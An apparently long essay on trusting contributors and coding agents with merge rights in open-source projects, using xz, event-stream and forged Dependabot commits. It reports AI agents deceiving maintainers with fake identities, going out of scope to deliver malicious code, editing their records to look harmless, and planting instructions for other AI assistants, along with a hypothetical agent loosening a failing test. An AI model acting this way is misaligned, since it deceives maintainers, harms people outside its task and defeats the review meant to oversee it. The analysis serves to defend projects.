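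Collin had done almost exactly this for version 5.4.5. Before the announcement, he noticed that the files had the wrong ownership and permission details and questioned Jia Tan, who would not admit to a simple mistake. Collin then compared the release with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and let it go out. That release was clean, but if he had repeated the comparison for 5.6.0, he would very likely have found the extra code. The LWN comment points out that if only a new maintainer's first release is checked, an attacker can wait for the second. Jia Tan's sixth release was the malicious one, so a trial period of one or two releases would have ended too early.

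### Is a track record worthless?

One could conclude from xz that a contributor's good record is no evidence that they can be trusted. The attacker built a long record of good work because it was needed to gain access, and the better the record, the sooner Collin would stop checking. Building it was also fairly cheap for anyone with money and patience. Schneier thinks the operation looks like the work of a state, which could easily afford to pay a programmer or two for 28 months. Two years of useful work did not rule out a patient attacker in xz, and whether a record of any length could is partly a question about probability.

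Yet projects can't run without promoting contributors to maintainer. Collin had more patches than he could handle, and the complaints about slow progress were plausible because progress was slow. If he had refused all help, xz would have had one exhausted maintainer and nobody to replace him. Most long-serving contributors are honest. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) describes sharing publishing rights with contributors as a widespread custom since the early days of npm. He had done it before without trouble.

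These two cases also can't show how often promotion goes wrong. They are famous because it did go wrong and someone noticed. Schneier doubts that xz was the only attempt of its kind, and if he is right, some may have succeeded undetected. Volunteers who earned a promotion and went on fixing bugs rarely get written about either.

Jia Tan's record was accurate about some things, so "worthless" is too strong. It showed that they could write competent code for a compression library and would respond to criticism, and they kept doing both until the end. It could not show their intentions. Until December 2022, they could change xz only by persuading Collin to merge a patch, so the early record showed how they behaved when someone else had the final say. Collin then reasonably used that record as grounds for letting them make changes without anyone else's approval.

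The promotion was more dangerous than it had to be because it removed review by a second person. A project can make someone a maintainer and still require another person to approve their changes, as Node.js does with its collaborators. At xz, Collin and Jia Tan would have had to approve each other's changes. The harmful test files might still have got through, as the typo did, but Jia Tan would at least have had to explain them to Collin.

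A good record could therefore be a reason to give an agent more or harder work without being a reason to stop reviewing its code. A project might reasonably let an agent with a long record of sound fixes attempt the calendar library's parser, but that record is much weaker support for letting the agent merge the result alone.

### The tired maintainer

A rule that two people must agree works only if both care, and Tarr didn't care about event-stream. Neither he nor his friends needed it. Every request to change it took him at least 20 minutes of thought about code he had abandoned years before, and he hated letting strangers down. If npm had required him to approve each of right9ctrl's releases, he would probably have done so just to make the request go away. Exhaustion led the maintainers of both event-stream and xz to accept help and made them less able to check the helper.

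In his statement, Tarr proposed that the people who depend on a package either pay its maintainer or help maintain it. He prefers the second option because he thinks the people who feel the consequences when something breaks should be responsible for it. Either would have helped at event-stream, whose users included large companies. Money might have helped Collin less, since his difficulties included his health, but it could have paid for a colleague he had chosen himself. He opened an account for donations in January 2025, almost ten months after the backdoor was disclosed.

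A maintainer can also abandon a package without handing it to someone else. Tarr did this with hundreds of his other packages, transferring them to an npm account whose password he had deliberately forgotten. This prevents anyone from slipping malware into them, but it also prevents security fixes. Tarr said that if right9ctrl had written a month later, he might have replied that he had abandoned event-stream too and couldn't give it away.

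In a third arrangement, volunteers leave the old package alone and continue it under a new name. The Changelog interviewers gave the example of CanCan, a Ruby package whose author stopped maintaining it. Other developers started a successor, CanCanCan, and users switched as it proved reliable. The new maintainers had to earn each user's trust separately, whereas right9ctrl inherited event-stream, with its two million downloads a week, after a single email. But many users never hear about the successor and stay on the old code.

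A coding agent can work through the neglected bug reports for a maintainer in Tarr's position, and it doesn't need to be a stranger with unknown motives. But the maintainer would be just as tired when deciding how much to trust it. They would have the same reason to hand over everything at once, and the same reluctance to look at the package again afterwards.

An agent's permissions should be easier to limit than Jia Tan's were. Jia Tan had done a year of good unpaid work, so it would have been awkward for Collin to say that he could help but never merge alone, and the complaints on the mailing list made it harder still. An agent has no claim to promotion, so a maintainer can leave its permissions unchanged indefinitely without being rude to anyone, although the person who runs it may still push for more.

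The maintainer can also let an agent merge code but publish the releases themselves. This would have mattered at xz because, according to Tukaani, the files in the repository were harmless without the part that Jia Tan added only to the releases. If Collin had kept building the releases from the repository himself, as he did in March 2023, he would have left that part out without knowing it existed. An attacker who could only merge might have tried to put the whole backdoor in the repository, where it would have been easier for others to find. The safeguard works only if the maintainer does the build. If Collin had merely approved files that Jia Tan had prepared, the backdoor would still have been released.

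## Forged bot commits and agents that deceived maintainers

Right9ctrl and Jia Tan each had to persuade a maintainer to give them access. In July 2023 other attackers used stolen access tokens, which let a program act on GitHub as a particular user, to make changes that they disguised as Dependabot's. The software security company Checkmarx reported the attack that September.

### Commits in Dependabot's name

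Checkmarx found the forged commits in hundreds of public and private repositories. The attackers' code collected passwords and keys that the projects had stored on GitHub. It also altered the projects' files to capture passwords that visitors typed into web forms. Checkmarx could not tell how the attackers had stolen the tokens.

Dependabot's name made people less likely to look at the forged commits. It gave the attackers no extra permission, since the tokens already let them change the code. A developer who sees an unknown author in a project's history may well open the change, but Dependabot's changes arrive so often that some developers have stopped looking at them. Anyone who did open a forged commit could easily have noticed that it changed the project's own code, while Dependabot normally changes version numbers.

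The disguise was possible because Git records whatever author name and email address the person making a commit supplies. For a pull request, GitHub also records which logged-in account opened it. JHipster's auto-merge rule checks that account, so a pull request from someone else's account would fail the check even if every commit in it had Dependabot's name. A cryptographic signature gives similar assurance about a single commit, since only someone with the right secret key can make one.

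Verifying a bot's identity doesn't protect against a stolen token, because GitHub can't tell an attacker who has the token from the bot. Even a correct account name is a poor guide to what a change will contain once a coding agent uses the account, as happened at PRQL. A rule that also checks the contents of a change, as Conan Center's did, is much harder to bypass with a name alone. But it needs a protected main branch, because otherwise someone with a stolen token may be able to add code directly, without opening a pull request for the rule to check.

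### A test that reached a real project

An agent can also deceive a project without a human attacker directing it. This happened in July 2026 during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

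In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent failures. Mythos 5 still went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

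In the most serious run, the agent opened a pull request containing malicious code on a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

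The fake supporters resemble the strangers who pressured Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz. That campaign took months and presumably needed at least one patient person to run it. All the unsanctioned activity at AISI took place between 25 and 28 July, and no person directed it.

A human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. A member of the public also grew suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

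AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents while they worked. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized this in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You just don't test without monitoring."

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it judged that some of the attempts had nearly succeeded, and had failed because of "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

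The conditions were unusual. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the task's instructions made the agent believe it could succeed only by leaving the permitted scope. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or not to deceive people, because until then it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

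Such behaviour also seems to be rare, even in tests. After separate incidents in its own hacking evaluations, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. To test this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident offline, with another AI system supplying realistic responses (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

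During a long task, the software running a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and corrected the misleading words in it. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation, and let the model carry on. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials.

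The researchers also asked the model about the situation separately. Once the summary contained about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task from the same summary, it attacked anyway, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

Other models did this too. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. All seven started from a summary in which the attack was already well under way, and continuing it may have been easier than starting one.

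Mythos 5 gave some plainly bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, which many human developers keep. Another was that the maintainer opened and merged their own pull requests within about a minute, which is ordinary for someone who works alone with a coding agent.

Every clearly invalid reason the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the details of the training.

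Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A maintainer who reads only the agent's description of a change could be similarly misled, as people at Red Hat were when they accepted Jia Tan's explanation of the errors in xz. Asking the agent about the change separately may work better, because Mythos 5 often answered a direct question correctly and then acted against its own answer.

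### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. The researchers counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as an open-source maintainer.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
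|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. That would be a large improvement if it held outside tests, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their conduct. This possibility appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better training for the lower attack rates. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's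 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A project that gives an agent merge rights needs it to behave well during routine work, when nothing looks like a test.

A low figure can also mean that a model was not capable enough. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry out the attack. OpenAI's two later models in the table attempted it more often. (Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low for another reason, because most of its runs hit a length limit before they finished.)

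AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the filters off (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) published the full results in September in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They put the model's rate of attempted delivery at 29%, close to the October figure.

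In the simulated projects, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and used them to dispute accurate security reviews in comments. It sometimes submitted harmless contributions before the malicious one, as Jia Tan did at xz. Many attempts ended early because the model couldn't solve the CAPTCHA required to open an account or get a disposable email address.

Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing. In 82% of the runs of these scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action. No operator was present, and the software sent a stock reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated the reply as permission in 44% of the runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

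Software projects produce many automatic messages of this kind. Cambridge's second bot, for example, approves Renovate's updates without looking at the code. Its approval is safe enough for a dependency bot, which does the same thing whatever the message contains. A coding agent might mistake such an approval for a person's consent to something that person never considered.

When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, attempts to deliver malicious code in the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Projects that use agents should include such lines, but 4 in 49 is still far too many if the instruction is the only thing protecting the main branch. A program that the agent can't overrule should also enforce the limits, as the nixpkgs merge bot does for maintainers.

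The simulations probably didn't fool GPT-6 Astra completely. In 89% of its runs in the October study, it correctly noted in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might be more careful with a real project. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour a failure to follow instructions, because the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real. They also found runs in which the model attacked a target after describing it as probably real.

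### Agents that read what strangers write

Text that an agent reads while working can redirect it, so even a well-behaved agent can submit a harmful change. The Mythos 5 agent at AISI tried to exploit this weakness in other AI systems. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the agent left instructions for AI coding assistants in a public GitHub discussion to try to get its code merged automatically. The attempt failed, but it targeted the kind of setup in which no person decides on the merge.

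Developers test how well their models resist such instructions. Before its release, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one outside benchmark, according to Anthropic. A few weeks later it created fake accounts to deceive a maintainer. Its resistance to manipulation evidently did not prevent this, so a good score on this kind of benchmark does not justify skipping checks on the agent's own conduct.

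A dependency bot mostly reads version numbers and release notes, and it does not take instructions from either. The agent that wrote the calendar library's parser fix started from a user's bug report and probably opened the user's broken file. If it could also merge, a stranger who wrote to the project would have some influence over the main code without a maintainer reviewing the change. A project could forbid merging by any agent that reads text from outsiders, but this would exclude most bug fixes. It could instead let such an agent merge only changes whose form a separate program can verify, such as formatting.

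### What the maintainer's refusal prevented

None of this shows how often ordinary coding agents sabotage projects. AISI gave its agents a hacking task and removed filters that the public versions have. It reported no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Even with Mythos 5, most runs stayed within bounds. An agent repairing a calendar parser has much less reason to attack anyone, so it would be a mistake to apply the 60% figure to it.

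The incident isn't an example of auto-merge failing, either. The pull request came from an account that the project had no reason to trust, and a rule like JHipster's would have left it for a person. A more useful comparison is with an agent that can already merge code and runs into an obstacle. Mythos 5 created fake accounts because a person had to approve its code, and it would have had nobody to deceive if it could have merged the code alone.

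It would also have been harder to catch. A maintainer may notice a false identity or an edited comment without fully understanding the code. AISI's alarm went off because the agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An agent with permission to merge would leave few such traces, and the harmful code might be the only clue.

Human review worked in this case, but this was one refusal by one maintainer. Collin let a sabotaged line through at xz, and people merged some of the malicious Axios updates themselves. In some of the GPT-6 Astra simulations, the simulated maintainer accepted the malicious code. Technical barriers also stopped many of the simulated attacks at the account-opening stage. Those barriers protect a project from outsiders, and an agent with merge rights is already past them.

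A milder version of the same problem is more likely in daily use. Suppose the calendar library's agent can't make its parser fix pass an old test, so it loosens the test and explains that the test was out of date. No attacker is involved, and the explanation may be right, but a maintainer who reads the diff can ask why a file that used to load now fails. An auto-merge rule would stop the change only if it barred the agent from editing existing tests.

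## What a track record can and cannot show

Suppose the maintainers of the calendar library have merged 300 changes from their coding agent, and none has caused trouble. They might reasonably ask whether they still need to read each one. That depends first on how similar the next change is to the last 300.

### Whose record it is

A contributor's history on GitHub is tied to an account, but it is evidence only about whoever was using that account. In May 2026 a developer at Fedora, the Linux distribution, found that an AI agent had been using an existing contributor's account. The agent reassigned bug reports, posted fabricated replies and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Fedora's installer, according to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*. The account's owner, Giovannini (2026), said that his credentials had been compromised and that he was not behind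 the activity. If so, anyone who trusted the agent because of the account's history was relying on someone else's work. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges. In the mailing-list discussion at Fedora (2026), one participant said that the affair was embarrassing for the project if a password had been stolen, and recalled earlier talk of requiring two-factor authentication.

The model behind an account can also change while its owner stays the same. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders and Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never did, so one version's behavior can be a poor guide to the next version's.

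Changing an agent's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. A single sentence about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, so a developer who deleted such a sentence while tidying the instructions could undo that improvement.

A track record also reflects the operator, who chooses the agent's tasks and may correct its work before anyone else sees it. If a maintainer reads every change before opening the pull request, the clean record belongs to both the maintainer and the agent. A colleague who runs the same agent without reading its work can't count on the same results.

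The relevant track record is therefore the whole configuration's: the model version, its instructions and tools, the kind of task, and the people who check the result. But the more precisely a project defines the configuration, the less history it has to judge by. If the record starts over with every model update, few agents will ever have a long one.

Meta has a workable compromise. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. Many of these changes come from an agent that follows "runbooks", prewritten prompts for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Meta keeps a separate record for each runbook. A runbook qualifies for merging without review only if it has had a minimum number of changes merged in the past 60 days, it has caused no production incidents, and people have rarely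 reverted or rejected its changes.

Meta lets runbooks with strong records merge changes that a risk model scores in the safer half, while other runbooks may merge only those in the safest fifth. An AI reviewer must also accept each change, and a person can still reject it during a short delay. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents, and any whose name contains certain words, such as "test".

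The published criteria don't mention the model version, so a runbook could apparently keep its record after switching to a new model. The 60-day window limits the problem by gradually dropping the old model's changes from the record.

RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. But RADAR selects changes predicted to be safe, so these rates ought to be lower even if the automated review adds nothing.

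### Who answers for a mistake

A volunteer's good record is reassuring partly because volunteers who merge something harmful damage their own reputations. A coding agent has no such stake, so the project needs to know which person's reputation is at risk when the agent merges code.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers give users rights over the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful, however much the agent did by itself. OpenAI's terms tell users to evaluate output for accuracy. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid.

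Such terms apply between the provider and the person running the agent. The people who install the calendar library never agreed to them, and a maintainer who merges a stranger's agent-written fix may not know who the stranger is. In practice, the maintainer will have to handle the complaints.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether anyone checked the change. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared providers' terms with the documentation for four coding agents and for GitHub's controls. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, while its documentation says the product can evaluate a change itself and record an approval. Farrag and Saber found no documented record of whether the user had done the checking that the terms require. So 300 approved merges could appear to have been carefully reviewed even if nobody had read the code.

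### Counting honest mistakes

How much do 300 clean merges prove about an agent that means no harm? Suppose it makes a serious mistake in a fixed share p of its changes, and each change is independent of the others. The chance of n clean changes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, find the value at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

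The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean merges, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 merges aren't enough to show it. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean merges.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. An agent with one serious mistake in 300 merges could have a true failure rate of up to 1.6%, and it would need about 170 more clean merges to bring the bound back to 1%.

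Few open-source projects can collect this much evidence. The median project in Raida and Hou's study received at most two agent pull requests a quarter, and at that rate it would take more than 37 years to reach 300. Meta can collect far more. A runbook that merges ten changes a day has 600 in its 60-day window, enough for a bound of 0.5%. At the highest daily limit of 2,000 changes, it would have 120,000, enough for a bound of 1 in 40,000.

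The formula also holds only if somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a third of them, the bound triples, and 300 apparently clean merges are consistent with a failure rate of 3%. Recent merges are weaker evidence, because people may not have found their failures yet. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked fixes to merged changes for 30 days and found that half of the changes that needed a fix got it only after the first week, so they would have looked clean when that week ended.

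It is also doubtful that an agent's changes are independent trials. An agent that misunderstands time zones may make the same mistake in every change that involves them, so 40 such changes are closer to one trial than to 40. If only ten of the calendar library's 300 merges touched the parser, the other 290 are weak evidence of how the agent handles it, and ten clean changes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

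Finally, the project has to decide what counts as a failure. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 2.3% of people's merged changes needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. A human contributor with that rate would have less than one chance in 1,000 of making 300 changes without needing a fix. A project that required a record with no fixes would turn away nearly everyone, so it makes more sense to require zero serious incidents but allow a low rate of reverts, as Meta does.

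### The cost of a mistake

A 1% failure rate is excellent for some changes and dangerously high for others, because the expected loss from a change is the failure rate multiplied by the damage a failure would do.

If a bad typo fix in the documentation takes ten minutes to repair, a 1% failure rate means an average of six seconds of repair work per change, so a two-minute review would waste time. A mistake in an application's login check could let strangers into people's accounts. If cleaning up afterwards would take 1,000 hours, the same failure rate means an average of ten hours of cleanup per change, and an hour of review is well worth it.

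These invented figures also give a rough threshold for each change. If review catches every mistake, the typo fix can go unread as long as the failure rate is below 20%, which about 15 clean merges would establish. The login change needs a rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean merges of similar changes. If the reviewer would catch only half of the mistakes, review is worth half as much, and 1,500 merges would be enough for the login change. So the case for trusting an agent's record is stronger where human review was weak to begin with.

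The 1,000 hours include only the developers' time. Most of the damage from a bad merge to a library falls on the people who installed it, so maintainers who leave them out of the calculation will set the threshold too low.

### The patient attacker

An honest agent's mistakes arrive more or less at random, so a long clean run is evidence that they are rare. An attacker chooses when to do harm. The appropriate formula is Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change the odds that a contributor is an attacker:

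posterior odds = prior odds × P(clean record | attacker) / P(clean record | honest)

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the record. The fraction compares how likely an attacker is to have such a record with how likely an honest contributor is to have one.

Suppose that one contributor in 1,000 is an attacker, and that honest contributors never do deliberate harm. If an attacker had a 10% chance of striking and being caught with each change, only about one attacker in 200 would still have a clean record after 50 changes. A clean record would then be very good evidence of honesty, because it would lower the odds that a contributor is an attacker from about one in 1,000 to about one in 200,000.

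A patient attacker, like Jia Tan at xz, does nothing wrong until they have the right to merge. The chance of a clean record is close to 100% for both this attacker and an honest contributor, so the fraction is close to one and the odds stay at one in 1,000 whether the record covers 50 changes or 5,000. If ordinary bugs also count against the record, a careful attacker may look slightly better than an honest contributor.

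Real attackers presumably differ in patience. If a fifth of them would outwait any trial, a clean record can cut the odds of an attacker to about one in 5,000 at best. A trial period is worth having because it removes careless and impatient attackers, but making it ten times longer doesn't help much against the rest.

With a coding agent, the attacker may be the operator or someone who has stolen the account. The model might also behave worse once nobody checks its work, and a record built entirely under human review can't rule that out.

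### Does a long record at least make attacks expensive?

Even so, requiring a long track record can deter attackers, since most probably won't spend two years fixing bugs for one chance at sabotage. In terms of Bayes' rule, the requirement lowers the prior odds that an applicant is an attacker. But it does so only while a record takes a lot of time and effort to build.

On 1 February 2026 someone created a GitHub account called Kai Gritun. Within two weeks the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a post for the security company Socket. CSO Online (2026) reported that projects accepted 23 of its commits across 22 repositories. The projects included well-known development tools such as Nx.

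Kai Gritun's GitHub profile didn't mention AI. But in an email to Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the database PouchDB, Kai Gritun introduced itself as an autonomous agent. It cited "6+ merged PRs" on another project, OpenClaw, and offered to start small to prove its quality.

Socket called this reputation farming, meaning activity intended to make an account look trustworthy. It argued that trust built so quickly could be turned into influence or money, and that it hardly mattered whether this particular agent had malicious instructions.

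No one appears to have found malicious code. CSO Online describes the contributions as non-malicious and says they passed human review, and Socket acknowledged that they improved the projects. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so its operator may simply have been looking for customers. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has some interest in the more alarming interpretation, but its argument about incentives doesn't depend on what this operator wanted.

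The record was weak evidence of the agent's competence. Six clean merges are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%, and 23 with one as high as 12%, even if everyone would have noticed a fault within two weeks. The agent's 103 pull requests were spread across 95 repositories, so hardly any maintainer had seen its work more than once or twice. In the email, Lawson was asked to rely on the judgement of other maintainers who had just as little experience with the agent.

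Jia Tan's campaign took more than two years and presumably a lot of skilled work. An operator with agents can build records in dozens of projects at once, under as many names as they like, and abandon the ones that go badly. Requiring a year of activity instead of a number of merges slows this down, but waiting takes the operator little effort if an agent is doing the work. The argument that a track record takes a lot of work to fake was a reasonable defence when people wrote the patches, but it is now much weaker for agents run by strangers.

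It holds up better when maintainers choose the agent and run it themselves. An outsider can't get that job by farming merges elsewhere. The prior odds of a malicious operator are then low because the maintainers know who the operator is, and the agent's record can go back to being evidence about honest mistakes. (The maintainers still have to protect the account and watch what the agent reads.)

Maintainers can also give an agent's merges in other people's projects less weight than its work on tasks they set themselves. But choosing those tasks and checking the work takes maintainers' time, which the agent was meant to save.

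### What happened to merged agent code

Several studies measure outcomes directly, but most use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, and the parts they use run from December 2024 to July 2025. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, used it to calculate how often projects merged each agent's work. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests by agents and people in projects with more than 100 stars, and looked for reverts in the 90 days after a merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later fixes in projects with at least 500 stars. These studies don't agree, and because they share a source, agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

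| Author | Pull requests merged | Reverted within 90 days | Confirmed fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| People | 76.4% | 11.5% | 2.3% (all agents in the same period: 3.7%) |

Codex has the best merge rate and the fewest reverts but also the most fixes, so someone could quote these figures selectively to recommend it or to warn against it. The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only a handful of cases.

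Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if the file it changed most later received a commit whose message looked like a revert. This could include reverts of somebody else's work on the same file, and it misses faults that people fixed in other ways. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because many of the agents' changes came from different projects. The human changes came from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, but agents opened only 9,750 pull requests in those projects. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 merged Codex changes must therefore have come from other projects, perhaps ones where people revert less.

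Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people more fairly, in the same projects over the same months. They used an AI judge, which they checked against human labels, to decide whether a later change fixed the earlier one. The odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This is probably the best evidence here that agents' merged code needed more repair, though the difference could be small. The same agent also opened about 70% of the fixes to agents' merges. Developers who can hand minor faults to an agent may fix things they would otherwise leave alone, so the ease of repair may explain some of the extra fixes.

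The signs available at the time of the merge only weakly predicted which changes would need fixing. The clearest sign was rework, as measured by the number of commits. Within a project, an agent's change that had taken ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a confirmed fix.

On security, Kraishan searched the added code for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the program. They turned up in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. A text search can't show whether a pattern is exploitable, and it misses weaknesses that depend on context, probably including some flawed login checks. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people, so there was more code that could contain a match.

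Size also complicates the evidence on churn, which is how much merged code is later rewritten. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025 and followed a sample of commits for up to three weeks. Agents' code had more churn than human code, though the differences were mostly small. Claude Code's commits had some of the highest churn.

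Kraishan found the opposite for Claude Code, which had the least churn of any group. But that measure divides the number of later commits by the number of lines in the original change, and Claude Code's changes were about nine times as long as people's, which could account for nearly all of its advantage. Churn also doesn't always mean failure. Developers rewrite code because it was wrong, because the project has grown, or because somebody has had a better idea, and Popescu and colleagues didn't separate these reasons.

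Merge rates are easy to collect but probably a poor guide to an agent's skill. According to Popescu and colleagues, Copilot can open a draft pull request by itself, whereas Codex opens one only after a person has approved the work. People can therefore discard Codex's failures before they are counted, while Copilot's stay on the public record. Merge rates also vary by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes.

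Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 353 of them and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were due to the project's workflow, for instance because someone else had already made the change, and the rest had no visible explanation. An agent's merge rate could also rise on a project with less demanding maintainers, even if its code were no better.

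The data end in July or August 2025, so all of this code predates the models a project would choose now. It was written before Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote PRQL's blank-lines change, and well before GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Popescu and colleagues add that the agents changed during data collection, so a figure for "Codex" averages several versions. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of whether today's agents are safe. The problems with the measures are likely to last longer, because a merge rate leaves out the same things whichever model wrote the code.

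### A record worth keeping

A project that wants to grant merge rights based on an agent's past work will have to record more than GitHub does by default. For the calendar library's parser fix, a useful entry would include the exact model version and its instructions. It would label the change as a parser fix, so that nobody later counted it with typo corrections. It would also list who reviewed the code, whether the reviewer was independent of whoever ran the agent, and how much rework the fix had needed.

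The maintainers would have to update the entry later. Perhaps they reverted the fix after three weeks, or a user found that it dropped the last event from some files. They should record how serious the problem was, because a missing event and a stolen password shouldn't both appear as "one defect". They should also distinguish a change that people have used for six months without complaint from one that has never been in a release.

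Such a record is harder to keep once the agent can merge alone, because reviewers, a main source of information about its mistakes, no longer check its changes. The project can keep some of that information by having someone read a random sample of the unattended merges afterwards. If an agent merges 3,000 changes and a reviewer examines 300 chosen at random without finding a serious fault, the bound is again about 1%, with a tenth of the effort of reading them all. The agent shouldn't know in advance which merges the reviewer will pick.

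A small library won't reach 300 parser changes this way, let alone 3,000. It could use evidence from other projects that use the same model and similar instructions for similar work, if they published their failures as well as their successes. Even then, much of the evidence would come from easier parsers, and a new model might arrive before there was enough evidence to use.

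## Tests and AI reviewers in place of human approval

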